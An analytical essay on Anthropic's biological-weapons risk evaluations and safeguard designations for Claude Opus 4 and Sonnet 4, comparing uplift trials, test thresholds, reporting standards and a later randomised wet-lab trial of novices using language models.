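Anthropic argues that the policy gives it a commercial reason to behave well. It cannot sell a model that needs safeguards until they are ready, so it loses customers if it prepares too slowly. It also argues that companies will compete to build better safety systems. The first argument is sound as long as Anthropic assesses its models honestly, because a company can also avoid delays by deciding that a model does not need safeguards.

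Anthropic used the stricter safeguards even though Opus 4's measured uplift was within the range the company had defined as acceptable. This is evidence of good faith, although the early preparation had made the decision much easier. It is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do if it could not rule out that a model needed stricter safeguards and had none ready.

### What happened to the promise to keep testing?

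Anthropic presented the designation as provisional. It promised to continue evaluating Opus 4 and wrote that it might remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold. It also raised the possibility of returning to ASL-2 in the longer report on the safeguards.

The next opportunity to confirm the designation came in August 2025 with Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic again applied ASL-3 "as a precautionary measure" and referred readers to the Claude 4 card for the reasons. Anthropic's policy did not require new tests, because Opus 4.1 was not notably more capable than Opus 4 and less than six months' worth of improvements had accumulated. Anthropic voluntarily ran some automated tests, but did not run an uplift trial or expert red teaming.

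Because Opus 4.1 already had ASL-3 protections, Anthropic focused on confirming that the model was well below ASL-4, rather than on whether it needed ASL-3. That was a sensible use of limited testing time, but it meant that Opus 4's unproven designation became the starting point for Opus 4.1. The automated tests could not have settled whether ASL-3 was needed anyway, because the results that had made Opus 4's status so uncertain came largely from tests with people.

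In September 2025, Anthropic still described the designation as precautionary, and Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were the only models with the new classifiers. Later that month, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, also under ASL-3. It again published no results from the acquisition trial or from Deloitte's red teaming, the two tests that might have shown most directly whether a novice gained too much from the model.

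### From CBRN-3 to CB-1

Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic dropped the rising series of ASL tiers and its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It kept the ASL-3 protections and committed to maintaining at least that level of protection for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do.

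Anthropic also removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the policy's risk categories and split chemical and biological weapons into novel and non-novel categories. The non-novel category, CB-1, roughly replaces the chemical and biological part of CBRN-3.

When Anthropic treats a model as having CB-1 capabilities, it gives the model the safeguards that those capabilities call for. This does not, on its own, mean that anyone has shown the model can help a novice make a weapon. Anthropic handled uncertain models the same way under version 2.2, so the newer wording in a 2026 document is not a belated confirmation of the decision on Opus 4.

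The new policy does require more explanation from Anthropic, which must publish a Risk Report every three to six months covering all its publicly deployed models and saying why it continues to deploy them. Williams and Freund welcome this but note that the reports still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose, and that independent review is mandatory only in narrow circumstances.

Anthropic does not appear to have published a final finding on whether Opus 4 crossed the CBRN-3 threshold. The practical need for one faded as stronger models arrived. The model summaries on Anthropic's Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026), dated 2 October 2026, open with Claude Sonnet 5.5, which came out sixteen months after Opus 4. A finding would still have had scientific value, because it could have shown whether a 2.53× uplift on a written plan was a false alarm or a sign of real danger, and so whether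 Anthropic had set its thresholds correctly.

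## Why did Claude Sonnet 4 stay at ASL-2?

Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4 nearly the same biology tests as Claude Opus 4 but kept it at ASL-2. The table also includes Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the earlier ASL-2 model, because much of the case for Sonnet 4's designation depends on comparing it with that model.

| Test | Threshold | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
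| Acquisition uplift trial | Up to 2.8× acceptable; 5× or more a significant added risk | 2.53× | 1.70× (earlier snapshot) | 1.53× (regraded) |
| Expert red teaming by Deloitte | None fixed | Substantially increased risk in parts of the process | Some improvement, not enough to increase harm | Similar to Sonnet 4 |
| Long-form virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 0.83 | 0.55 | Below Sonnet 4 |
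| Long-form virology task 2 | Same | 0.720 | 0.635 | Below Sonnet 4 |
| VCT | 22.1% | 41.1% | 36% | Between the two |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 | 18 |
| LAB-Bench subset | Human level on all four tasks | Reached on three | Nearing human level | Below Sonnet 4 on three |
| DNA synthesis screening evasion | Whole task completed for at least one pathogen | Not completed | Not completed | Not completed |
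| Creative biology | None clear; a score like Claude 3.7 Sonnet's is weak evidence against ASL-4 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Short-horizon computational biology | A lower bound for each of six tasks | Clearly below on four | Clearly below on four | Clearly below on four |
| ASL-4 expert red teaming | None fixed | No overall advance | No finding published | Far from ASL-4 |

The two VCT percentages come from later documents. Anthropic reported Opus 4's in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4's in the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, a model released in October 2025.

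Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were on the same side of every numerical ASL-3 threshold except the one for virology task 1, which only Opus 4 crossed. The thresholds alone therefore cannot explain why the models received different designations, and Anthropic had to judge how far each model was from them.

### Which tests separated the models?

Three tests showed a clear difference between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. In the acquisition trial, people with Opus 4 scored 21 points higher than people with Sonnet 4. On virology task 1, the gap was 28 points. Deloitte's specialists thought that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in parts of the process and that Sonnet 4 did not.

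The two models performed similarly on the other tests. They tied on Deloitte's 33 questions, and neither could complete the DNA screening task. Opus 4 was 0.08 ahead on creative biology, but if the published ± figures are half-widths of 95% confidence intervals, the margin of error on that difference is about 0.11, so this lead could be chance. Its lead on virology task 2 was small, and probably smaller per attempt. A five-point lead on the VCT, which has about 300 questions, could also be chance.

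Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 are closer on LAB-Bench than they seemed in May 2025. The Haiku 4.5 card gives Sonnet 4 a score of 0.74 on ProtocolQA, which tests correcting laboratory protocols. That is higher than the 0.68 Anthropic had published for Opus 4 two months earlier, although Opus 4 had the best ProtocolQA score of any model in the original card. The two models are one point apart on SeqQA, which tests questions about sequences. Opus 4 still leads by six points on the cloning problems and eight on reading figures.

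The tests on which the two models differed were also closer to the threat Anthropic had in mind, a long project with repeated help from a model. Most of the other tests consist of short questions. Opus 4's advantage seems to have been in extended work rather than knowledge of biology, which supports treating the models differently even though they tied on many tests.

Deloitte worked on all three tests that separated the models, so its specialists could have skewed all three toward Opus 4 if they were too impressed by it. However, Deloitte also worked on the 33 questions and virology task 2, where the models were level or close, so it did not find a large gap in every test it worked on.

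### Anthropic's case

Anthropic gives three main reasons for keeping Sonnet 4 at ASL-2. People got less uplift from it than from Opus 4. Deloitte found it similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly below Opus 4. It improved on some of the virology work, but much less than Opus 4 did.

The comparison with Claude 3.7 Sonnet matters most because Anthropic had already judged that model "sufficiently far below" the CBRN-3 threshold. If Sonnet 4 was about equally capable in the relevant ways, the same judgement should apply to it. The uplift figures of 1.53× and 1.70× fit this argument well. If the control group scored about 25% in both rounds, the difference between them is about four points on the rubric, far too little to detect with groups of 8 to 10 people.

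The gap between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, by contrast, is too large to put down to chance. Assume nine people in each group. If the published ± figures are standard deviations, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

√(13²/9 + 11²/9) ≈ 5.7 points,

and the 95% interval for the 21-point gap is about 10 to 32 points. If the ± figures are already 95% half-widths, the interval is about 4 to 38 points. Zero lies outside both. This comparison also avoids the control group, which causes most of the uncertainty in the uplift figures.

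Sonnet 4 was also much less likely than Opus 4 to be above the acceptable range. By the same rough method used for Opus 4, the chance that Sonnet 4's true uplift exceeded 2.8× is about 0.5% if ± means a standard deviation and about 5% if it means a half-width. For Opus 4, the figures are around 30% and 36%. On the trial alone, it was reasonable to be worried about Opus 4 and fairly relaxed about Sonnet 4.

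But the 21-point gap does not show how far Sonnet 4 was from the threshold, because Anthropic never determined where Opus 4 stood. Sonnet 4 was probably safely below the threshold if Opus 4 was just under it, but could have been close to it if Opus 4 was well above it. The comparison with Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a similar weakness, since it depends on the earlier verdict on that model, and Anthropic had thought there was a substantial chance that its successor would need ASL-3.

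### Below the threshold, or far below it?

Under its rule, Anthropic needed positive evidence that Sonnet 4 was far below the threshold to keep the model at ASL-2. A score just below the threshold was not enough.

The virology results do not explain why Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2, since both of its scores were in the range Anthropic describes as "requiring additional evaluation". Anthropic notes that the model was below the rule-in line, but that is not enough to explain the decision, because Opus 4 was also below that line on task 2.

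Perhaps the acquisition trial and the red teaming were the additional evaluation. That would be sensible, since both are closer to the real concern than an automated task. But Anthropic does not make this argument explicitly, and it described the Sonnet 4 trial results as initial.

Anthropic also described Sonnet 4's distance from the thresholds in two ways. It wrote in the system card that the model's modest improvements "remained below the ASL-3 thresholds of concern". It used almost the same sentence in a footnote to its report on the ASL-3 safeguards, published the same month, but wrote that the improvements "did not approach" those thresholds. Only the stronger wording, "did not approach", would satisfy the policy.

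The published results support the stronger wording on some tests and contradict it on others. Sonnet 4's uplift of 1.70× was 39% below the 2.8× threshold, whereas Opus 4's was 10% below. Its 17 correct answers were also well short of 27. But Sonnet 4 had passed the VCT threshold by about 14 points, and Anthropic described it as "nearing the human baseline" on LAB-Bench, although both are weak tests of danger.

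A more specific doubt comes from later figures in the Haiku 4.5 card, which splits Sonnet 4's virology scores into sequence design and laboratory protocols, as Anthropic had already done for Opus 4.

| Part of the work | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1, sequence design | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Task 1, protocols | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Task 2, sequence design | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Task 2, protocols | 0.79 | 0.84 |

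Opus 4's advantage over Sonnet 4 was entirely in sequence design. Sonnet 4 was as good at writing laboratory protocols on task 1 and slightly better on task 2. The gap between the models is very relevant if computational design is the hardest step for a novice, but if laboratory work is the hardest, the virology tasks give little reason to consider Sonnet 4 safer than Opus 4. Anthropic writes that it is uncertain about the relative importance of theoretical knowledge and hands-on skill, so it could not have determined from the virology scores how much the gap matters.

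These scores imply totals of 0.60 on task 1 and 0.58 on task 2, compared with the original 0.55 and 0.635. Both new totals are still in the middle zone.

### The earlier snapshot

The best evidence for keeping Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 comes from the acquisition trial, in which participants used an earlier, unreleased snapshot of the model. Anthropic considered that snapshot "likely less capable" than the final one. Its summary of the Sonnet 4 results includes this caveat, but its account of the trial gives the 1.70× figure without it.

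Anthropic reported no uplift trial of a strong version of Sonnet 4. This is an awkward exception to its practice of compiling the scores from all snapshots, which guards against underestimating a model only if Anthropic tests a strong version.

How much the snapshot matters depends on how much better the final model was, which Anthropic did not estimate. To reach Opus 4's uplift, people using the final Sonnet 4 would have had to average 63% instead of 42%. That seems unlikely, because the snapshot was only about four points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from the previous generation.

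A smaller improvement would still have weakened the case for ASL-2. If the final model had raised the average by ten points, to 52%, the uplift would have been 2.08×, and the chance of a true uplift above 2.8× would have been about 6% or 15%, depending on what ± means. Under the reading that gives 6%, a gain of about six points would have pushed the upper end of the 95% interval past 2.8×. Under the other reading, the upper end was already past 2.8× without any gain.

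Sonnet 4 would still have looked safer than Opus 4 in any of these cases, so the use of a snapshot instead of the final model is a poor reason to think that the two models belonged at the same level. It does give good reason to doubt that Anthropic had shown Sonnet 4 to be far enough below the threshold. A second trial with the final model would have been the obvious way to resolve that doubt.

### What was at stake in a mistake?

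Wrongly keeping Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 would also have undermined the safeguards on Opus 4. Someone blocked by the new classifiers on Opus 4 could turn to Sonnet 4, which had trained refusals and Anthropic's general monitoring but no such classifiers. If that person could get past Sonnet 4's refusals, the Opus 4 classifiers would lower the available uplift from 2.53× to only 1.70×, judging by the trial, rather than to 1×. ASL-3 for Opus 4 therefore made sense as a precaution only if the help available from Sonnet 4 was acceptable.

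Sonnet 4 was also cheaper and easier to get, so wrongly leaving it at ASL-2 would have given more people access to a dangerous ability. A classifier that reads every conversation adds proportionally more to the cost of a cheap model, which gave Anthropic a commercial incentive to avoid the stricter safeguards, though nothing it has published suggests that cost influenced the decision.

The simple comparison of costs that favours caution for Opus 4 gives no clear answer here. With the illustrative break-even probability of about 1%, the trial's estimates of Sonnet 4's chance of exceeding 2.8×, 0.5% and 5%, fall on opposite sides. (An uplift above 2.8× on paper is not the same as crossing the CBRN-3 threshold, so the relevant probability could be lower or higher.)

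Keeping Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 was defensible and probably right. The policy required Anthropic to show that Sonnet 4 was sufficiently far below the threshold, but the published evidence supports that claim less well than it supports the claim that Sonnet 4 was clearly less dangerous than Opus 4.

### Did Anthropic publish the further testing?

When Anthropic released the models, it planned to extend its work on Sonnet 4 "with further analysis and testing", though it did not expect the results to change the ASL-2 decision. It does not appear to have published an extended uplift trial. Its September 2025 post on biological risk presented the acquisition trial again, but its text contains no new result for the final version of Sonnet 4. The closest thing to a follow-up is the set of revised automated scores in the Haiku 4.5 card, which do not involve human participants.

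Anthropic released the next Sonnet model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, four months after Sonnet 4 and placed it under ASL-3, again as a precaution. Anthropic did not run a new uplift trial. It reasoned that Sonnet 4.5 should have the same safeguards as Opus 4 because it performed about as well on the automated tests.

Anthropic also kept Claude Haiku 4.5 at ASL-2 in October, based on automated tests alone, largely because it found the model similar to Sonnet 4. Haiku 4.5 scored 0.76 on virology task 1, well above Sonnet 4 and 0.04 below the rule-in threshold. It scored 0.17 on task 2, and Anthropic concluded that it was not reliably good at sequence design.

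Haiku 4.5's score of 0.17 is clearly below the 50% rule-out line, whereas Sonnet 4 was not clearly below it on either task. The virology evidence for placing Haiku 4.5 at ASL-2 was therefore stronger than the evidence for Sonnet 4, the model Anthropic compared it with. The May 2025 decisions had become reference points for later models, with Opus 4 representing ASL-3 and Sonnet 4 representing ASL-2, although Anthropic had not established exactly where either model fell relative to the ASL-3 threshold.

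The distinction between model sizes did not last. According to its Transparency Hub in October 2026, Anthropic treats both Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities and gives them corresponding safeguards, including automated filters against this kind of misuse.

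## Do these results show that a novice could make a biological weapon?

These results do not show that a novice could make a biological weapon. In Anthropic's tests, people and models wrote plans, answered questions and worked on computers, but nobody had to make anything in a laboratory. Anthropic calls trials of written plans "imperfect proxies" for real attempts, which also depend on tacit knowledge, access to materials and the attacker's persistence. It warns in the Claude Opus 4.5 system card that success at writing a protocol "may correlate poorly to real-world execution". Anthropic has not published its model of real-world uplift, so outsiders cannot check how the model accounts for this gap.

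The results do not show that a novice would fail, either. When Anthropic released Opus 4, there was almost no evidence on how much language models help beginners with physical laboratory work. A randomised trial has since provided some. Its participants could use several models, including Opus 4.

### Epoch AI's review of the tests

Ho and Berg reviewed the biology tests of eight AI companies for Epoch AI in June 2025. They found no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They also thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3.

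The most common tests were public question sets, which made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models had quickly overtaken experts on most of these sets, but Ho and Berg think such tests almost always leave out the complications of real work. The companies described most of their other tests too briefly for outsiders to judge them. None of the tests measured whether a person could do the physical work.

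These findings are compatible with support for ASL-3 because Anthropic's policy put the burden of proof on ruling out the danger, and the tests could not do that. (The same reasoning is awkward for Claude Sonnet 4, because tests too weak to show that one model is dangerous may also be too weak to show that another is safe.)

Anthropic still reported more biology tests than its competitors. Ho and Berg counted ten for Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and found no published results from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. They considered o4-mini broadly as capable as Opus 4, but could not tell how o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's acquisition trial. The ASL-3 designation is therefore no evidence that Opus 4 was more dangerous than rival models.

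### How complete was Anthropic's reporting?

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, August 2025) is a reporting standard that gives a more systematic way to judge what a company discloses about its chemical and biological tests. It sets out 28 criteria, written after consulting 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies, and a report earns full, half or no credit on each. The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a report on a badly designed test can earn full marks if it describes the test well enough for readers to see the flaws.

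The table compares the Claude 4 system card with some of the main criteria. It is a rough check and not a formal score.

| What STREAM asks for | What the Claude 4 card provides |
|---|---|
| The threat that each test is relevant to | A clear account of the attackers and the help they might get |
| Results that would rule a capability in or out | Thresholds for most tests, but no clear one for creative biology and no explanation of results between the two lines in the acquisition trial |
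| The number of questions or subtasks | 33 bioweapons knowledge questions, but no number of subtasks for the virology tasks |
| How the graders worked | Deloitte's role in the acquisition trial, but not its rubric or whether the graders knew who had used Claude |
| The exact version of the model | The final model for most scores, but a ceiling across several snapshots for virology task 2 |
| Scores with a measure of uncertainty | ± figures for some tests, without a definition, and VCT scores only in a chart |
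| Who the human comparison group were | Qualifications for the bioweapons questions, but not for the acquisition trial |
| How the evidence supports the conclusion | A summary of the reasoning, but not the probabilistic model behind the estimates of real risk |

The Claude 4 card does best on explaining the threat and worst on giving the details a reader would need to check a score. Some of the gaps may protect sensitive information. In those cases, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that a company give the details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in its report. The card contains no findings from the American or British institute.

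Meeting every STREAM criterion would not have settled the argument over Opus 4. The first version of STREAM is designed for question sets and similar automated tests, and McCaslin and colleagues do not consider it sufficient for uplift trials or red teaming, the two kinds of test that mattered most to the decision. In a footnote on the acquisition trial, they say such trials could be very informative but may have limited value if outsiders cannot examine the method.

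### Is laboratory skill the real barrier?

People who doubt that language models add much to biological risk make two main arguments, both about the physical world. One is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, especially the kind gained only through hands-on practice. Even a perfect explanation of a technique from a model may be of little use to someone who has never done it. Neither the multiple-choice tests nor the acquisition trial measured this kind of skill.

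The other argument is that a novice would struggle to get a laboratory. Ho and Berg quote virologists who point out that making a synthetic virus takes a well-equipped one, which is expensive to set up and run and hard to acquire unnoticed. They also cite a critic, Norwood, who argues that attackers would have to test their work repeatedly in the real world, and that companies' assessments concentrate on the design stage. Anthropic's acquisition trial may have asked participants how they would get a laboratory, but actually getting one is much harder than planning to.

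Both arguments have counterarguments. Ho and Berg note that expert virologists do not seem to rank hands-on skill far above the other obstacles. Some tacit knowledge can also be put into words, such as the unwritten tricks researchers tell each other, and a model may have learned these. As for access, many people already work in suitable laboratories. Anthropic adds that DNA synthesis has become cheaper and standard kits and equipment easier to buy, so a lack of materials now protects the public less than before.

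Neither reply shows that the barriers are low. People who already work in a virology laboratory probably have more than basic training, so those with the easiest access are often not the novices in Anthropic's ASL-3 scenario. The argument about skill is easier to test, because researchers can give beginners a laboratory and see what they can do.

### The early human studies

The first studies were too small or too old to show much about Opus 4. The 2023 experiment, apparently a red-team study by the RAND Corporation, found no significant benefit from language models, but it tested only written plans, so it could not settle the argument about laboratory skill. The study recommended watching how the technology developed.

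Anthropic ran a pilot study in a laboratory in 2024. Eight people followed basic biology protocols, some with the internet and a version of Claude, and others with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence that Claude helped, but everyone in both groups did surprisingly well.

Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of a barrier than many people think. The evidence is weak because the protocols were fairly basic. The lack of uplift is not very informative either, since a model can add little when people already succeed without it. A useful trial would need harder tasks and many more people.

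### A randomised trial in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind so far. The research non-profit Active Site ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. About four-fifths came from STEM fields, so the group resembled the people with "basic STEM backgrounds" described in Anthropic's threshold.

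All participants had four hours of training in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The researchers blocked AI tools for the second group, including AI summaries in search engines.

The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks. Three of these formed the "core sequence", which models building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. For safety, the tasks used harmless materials that did not fit together into anything dangerous. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to work out which methods and materials to use. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

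The models made no measurable difference to the main outcome. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the team, gives the success rates for individual tasks.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% |
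| Cell culture | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning (assembling DNA) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. The difference in cell culture came closest (P = 0.059). It was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions (P = 0.025), though Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks. People with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier.

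### How much help could the trial have missed?

So few people succeeded that the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference in its main outcome. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Four people succeeded in one group and five in the other, so different results for one or two people could have reversed the order.

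The team therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which it chose after the trial. It estimated that access to language models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, but the estimated probability of some benefit is about 86%. The group with language models also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked within the tasks. So the language models probably helped people get further, even if they rarely helped them finish.

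The data do not support multiplying 1.4 by itself for each step of a longer project. Only people who had succeeded at cell culture could try to produce a virus. If success at virus production had been unrelated to success at molecular cloning, about 2% of the internet group would have completed the whole core sequence. The actual figure was more than three times as high, so the same few people evidently tended to succeed at both tasks. For an attack, the ability of these few people may matter more than average ability.

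The trial gives some support to both sides of the debate about tacit knowledge. More than half of the internet group learned to grow human cells without a teacher, although specialists usually learn this skill from a mentor. Five beginners without AI completed the whole core sequence in eight weeks. But more than 90% of each group did not finish it, even though they had a fully equipped laboratory.

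### Which models did the participants use?

At the start of the trial, participants in the model group could use Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 models, and several OpenAI models, including o3. They got GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. They could switch between models or use several at once, so the results do not show the effect of Opus 4 alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the classifiers Anthropic introduced with ASL-3 do not explain the small effect.

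This is almost certainly the large laboratory study that Anthropic said in September 2025 it was co-sponsoring through the Frontier Model Forum, together with the non-profit Sentinel Bio. Hong and colleagues name both organisations as funders, along with the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. They thank Anthropic staff for help with the study's design and operations, and also thank staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other AI companies.

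The funding is a reason for some caution, because AI companies have an interest in what such a trial finds. However, the funders had no authority over the design. The team registered its main outcome in advance and wrote its analysis code before learning which participants were in which group. After the trial, but still before it knew the groups, the team lowered the threshold for successful virus production to match what its own staff could achieve.

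### Does the trial put Opus 4 below Anthropic's threshold?

Anthropic originally intended its 2.8× limit for real-world uplift. Hong and colleagues' trial comes closer to measuring that than the acquisition trial did, and its results are below the limit. For the core sequence, the raw counts give a 95% interval for uplift of 0.24 to 2.62. The pooled model gives an estimate of 1.32, with a narrower interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

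The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not transform what an average beginner could do in a laboratory, but weaker evidence about the chance of a successful attack. The participants did not have to find a laboratory, buy materials or join the separate tasks into one project, so the trial did not test whether a model would help with those steps. They also worked part-time for eight weeks, whereas the attackers in Anthropic's scenario have up to a year.

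Before the results came out, Ho and Berg predicted that laboratory trials could overstate uplift if the tasks are too simple or if the trial supplies equipment that attackers would struggle to get. Trials might also understate uplift, because real attackers have more time and stronger motives. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

Uplift in a laboratory also has no fixed relationship to the risk of an outbreak. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a survey of specialists and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction). They expected that if a future version of the trial found a 5× uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. If they are right, even a 5× uplift, which Anthropic called a significant additional risk, would raise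 the danger by much less than fivefold.

### Why did the models help so little?

The effect was smaller than specialists and superforecasters had predicted. They expected 27% of people with models to complete the core sequence, compared with 12% of those without. Luca Righetti of the research organisation METR helped to lead the trial, and METR (2026) reports that several people lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat after seeing the results.

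One likely reason is that novices cannot always recognise a bad answer. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for molecular cloning they often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but they were no more likely to request the right ones. Opus 4 had done very well at sequence design on Anthropic's virology tasks, but there it had specialist software and the graders counted its best attempts, advantages that a beginner in a chat window did not have.

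Text may also be a poor way to teach manual work. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, and the group with access to models became less confident in them between the second and eighth weeks.

The participants may also not have known how to use the models well. Four in ten never uploaded an image, although a photograph might help a model to diagnose a failed experiment. METR considers this one of the main reasons the trial could understate what the models can do. But participants who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more successful at cell culture. Practice with the models may matter less than it seems, or the heavy users may have been the people who were struggling most.

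The results are quite different when people work only on computers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models did significantly better than novices with only the internet, and outperformed experts on biosecurity-relevant tasks. This agrees with the large uplift in Anthropic's acquisition trial. Together, the studies suggest that mid-2025 models could help a beginner a lot with written work but much less with lab work.

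### Anthropic's trials in 2026

Anthropic has since moved its trials away from the novice question. It released Claude Opus 4.6 under ASL-3 in February 2026. The two uplift trials it ran for that model used people with PhD-level training, because Anthropic was now trying to rule out ASL-4. Both trials still tested written work.

In one study, Anthropic split 20 molecular biologists with PhDs into a group with Claude and a group with only the internet. They had up to 20 hours over three days to write reports on new kinds of biological work. The group with Claude scored about twice as high, but the expert graders did not broadly agree that any plan was highly creative or likely to succeed. Opus 4.6 was not significantly more helpful than Opus 4.5.

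The other trial repeated a task that Anthropic had already used to test Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, which was to write a protocol for reconstructing a virus.

| Model | Time allowed | Average score with Claude | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 0.52 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 0.61 | 5.6 |

(Anthropic had earlier reported an average score of 0.668 and 5.8 critical failures for Opus 4.5, and does not explain the change.)

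The newer Opus 4.6 seems to have been less helpful than Opus 4.5, but its users had one day less to work. The order of the results exactly matches the order of the time allowed, so the trial is weak evidence of which model is best. Anthropic acknowledges that the different conditions may explain some of the differences in results.

Anthropic also lowered the threshold for average critical failures from 4.5 to 1.8, after further analysis and advice from experts. The change makes sense in one respect, since a single critical failure would probably ruin a protocol. But it also made the threshold harder to reach, after Opus 4.5 had come within about one failure of the old one. Opus 4.6 would not have reached the old threshold either, so the change did not affect the decision on that model.

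These trials provide little evidence about novices. Anthropic's red teamers found that Opus 4.6 presented plausible and implausible ideas with similar confidence. An expert can correct some of a model's mistakes, but a beginner would find it hard to tell which ideas were plausible. Anthropic's automated tests were also of little use for this question by then, because Opus 4.6 had reached or crossed the thresholds on every ASL-3 test that Anthropic still used, except DNA synthesis screening.

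Laboratory trials could fill this gap, but they are slow. METR reports that the 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and that companies released four new frontier models while it was running. METR recommends repeating such trials about every six months and developing safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models.
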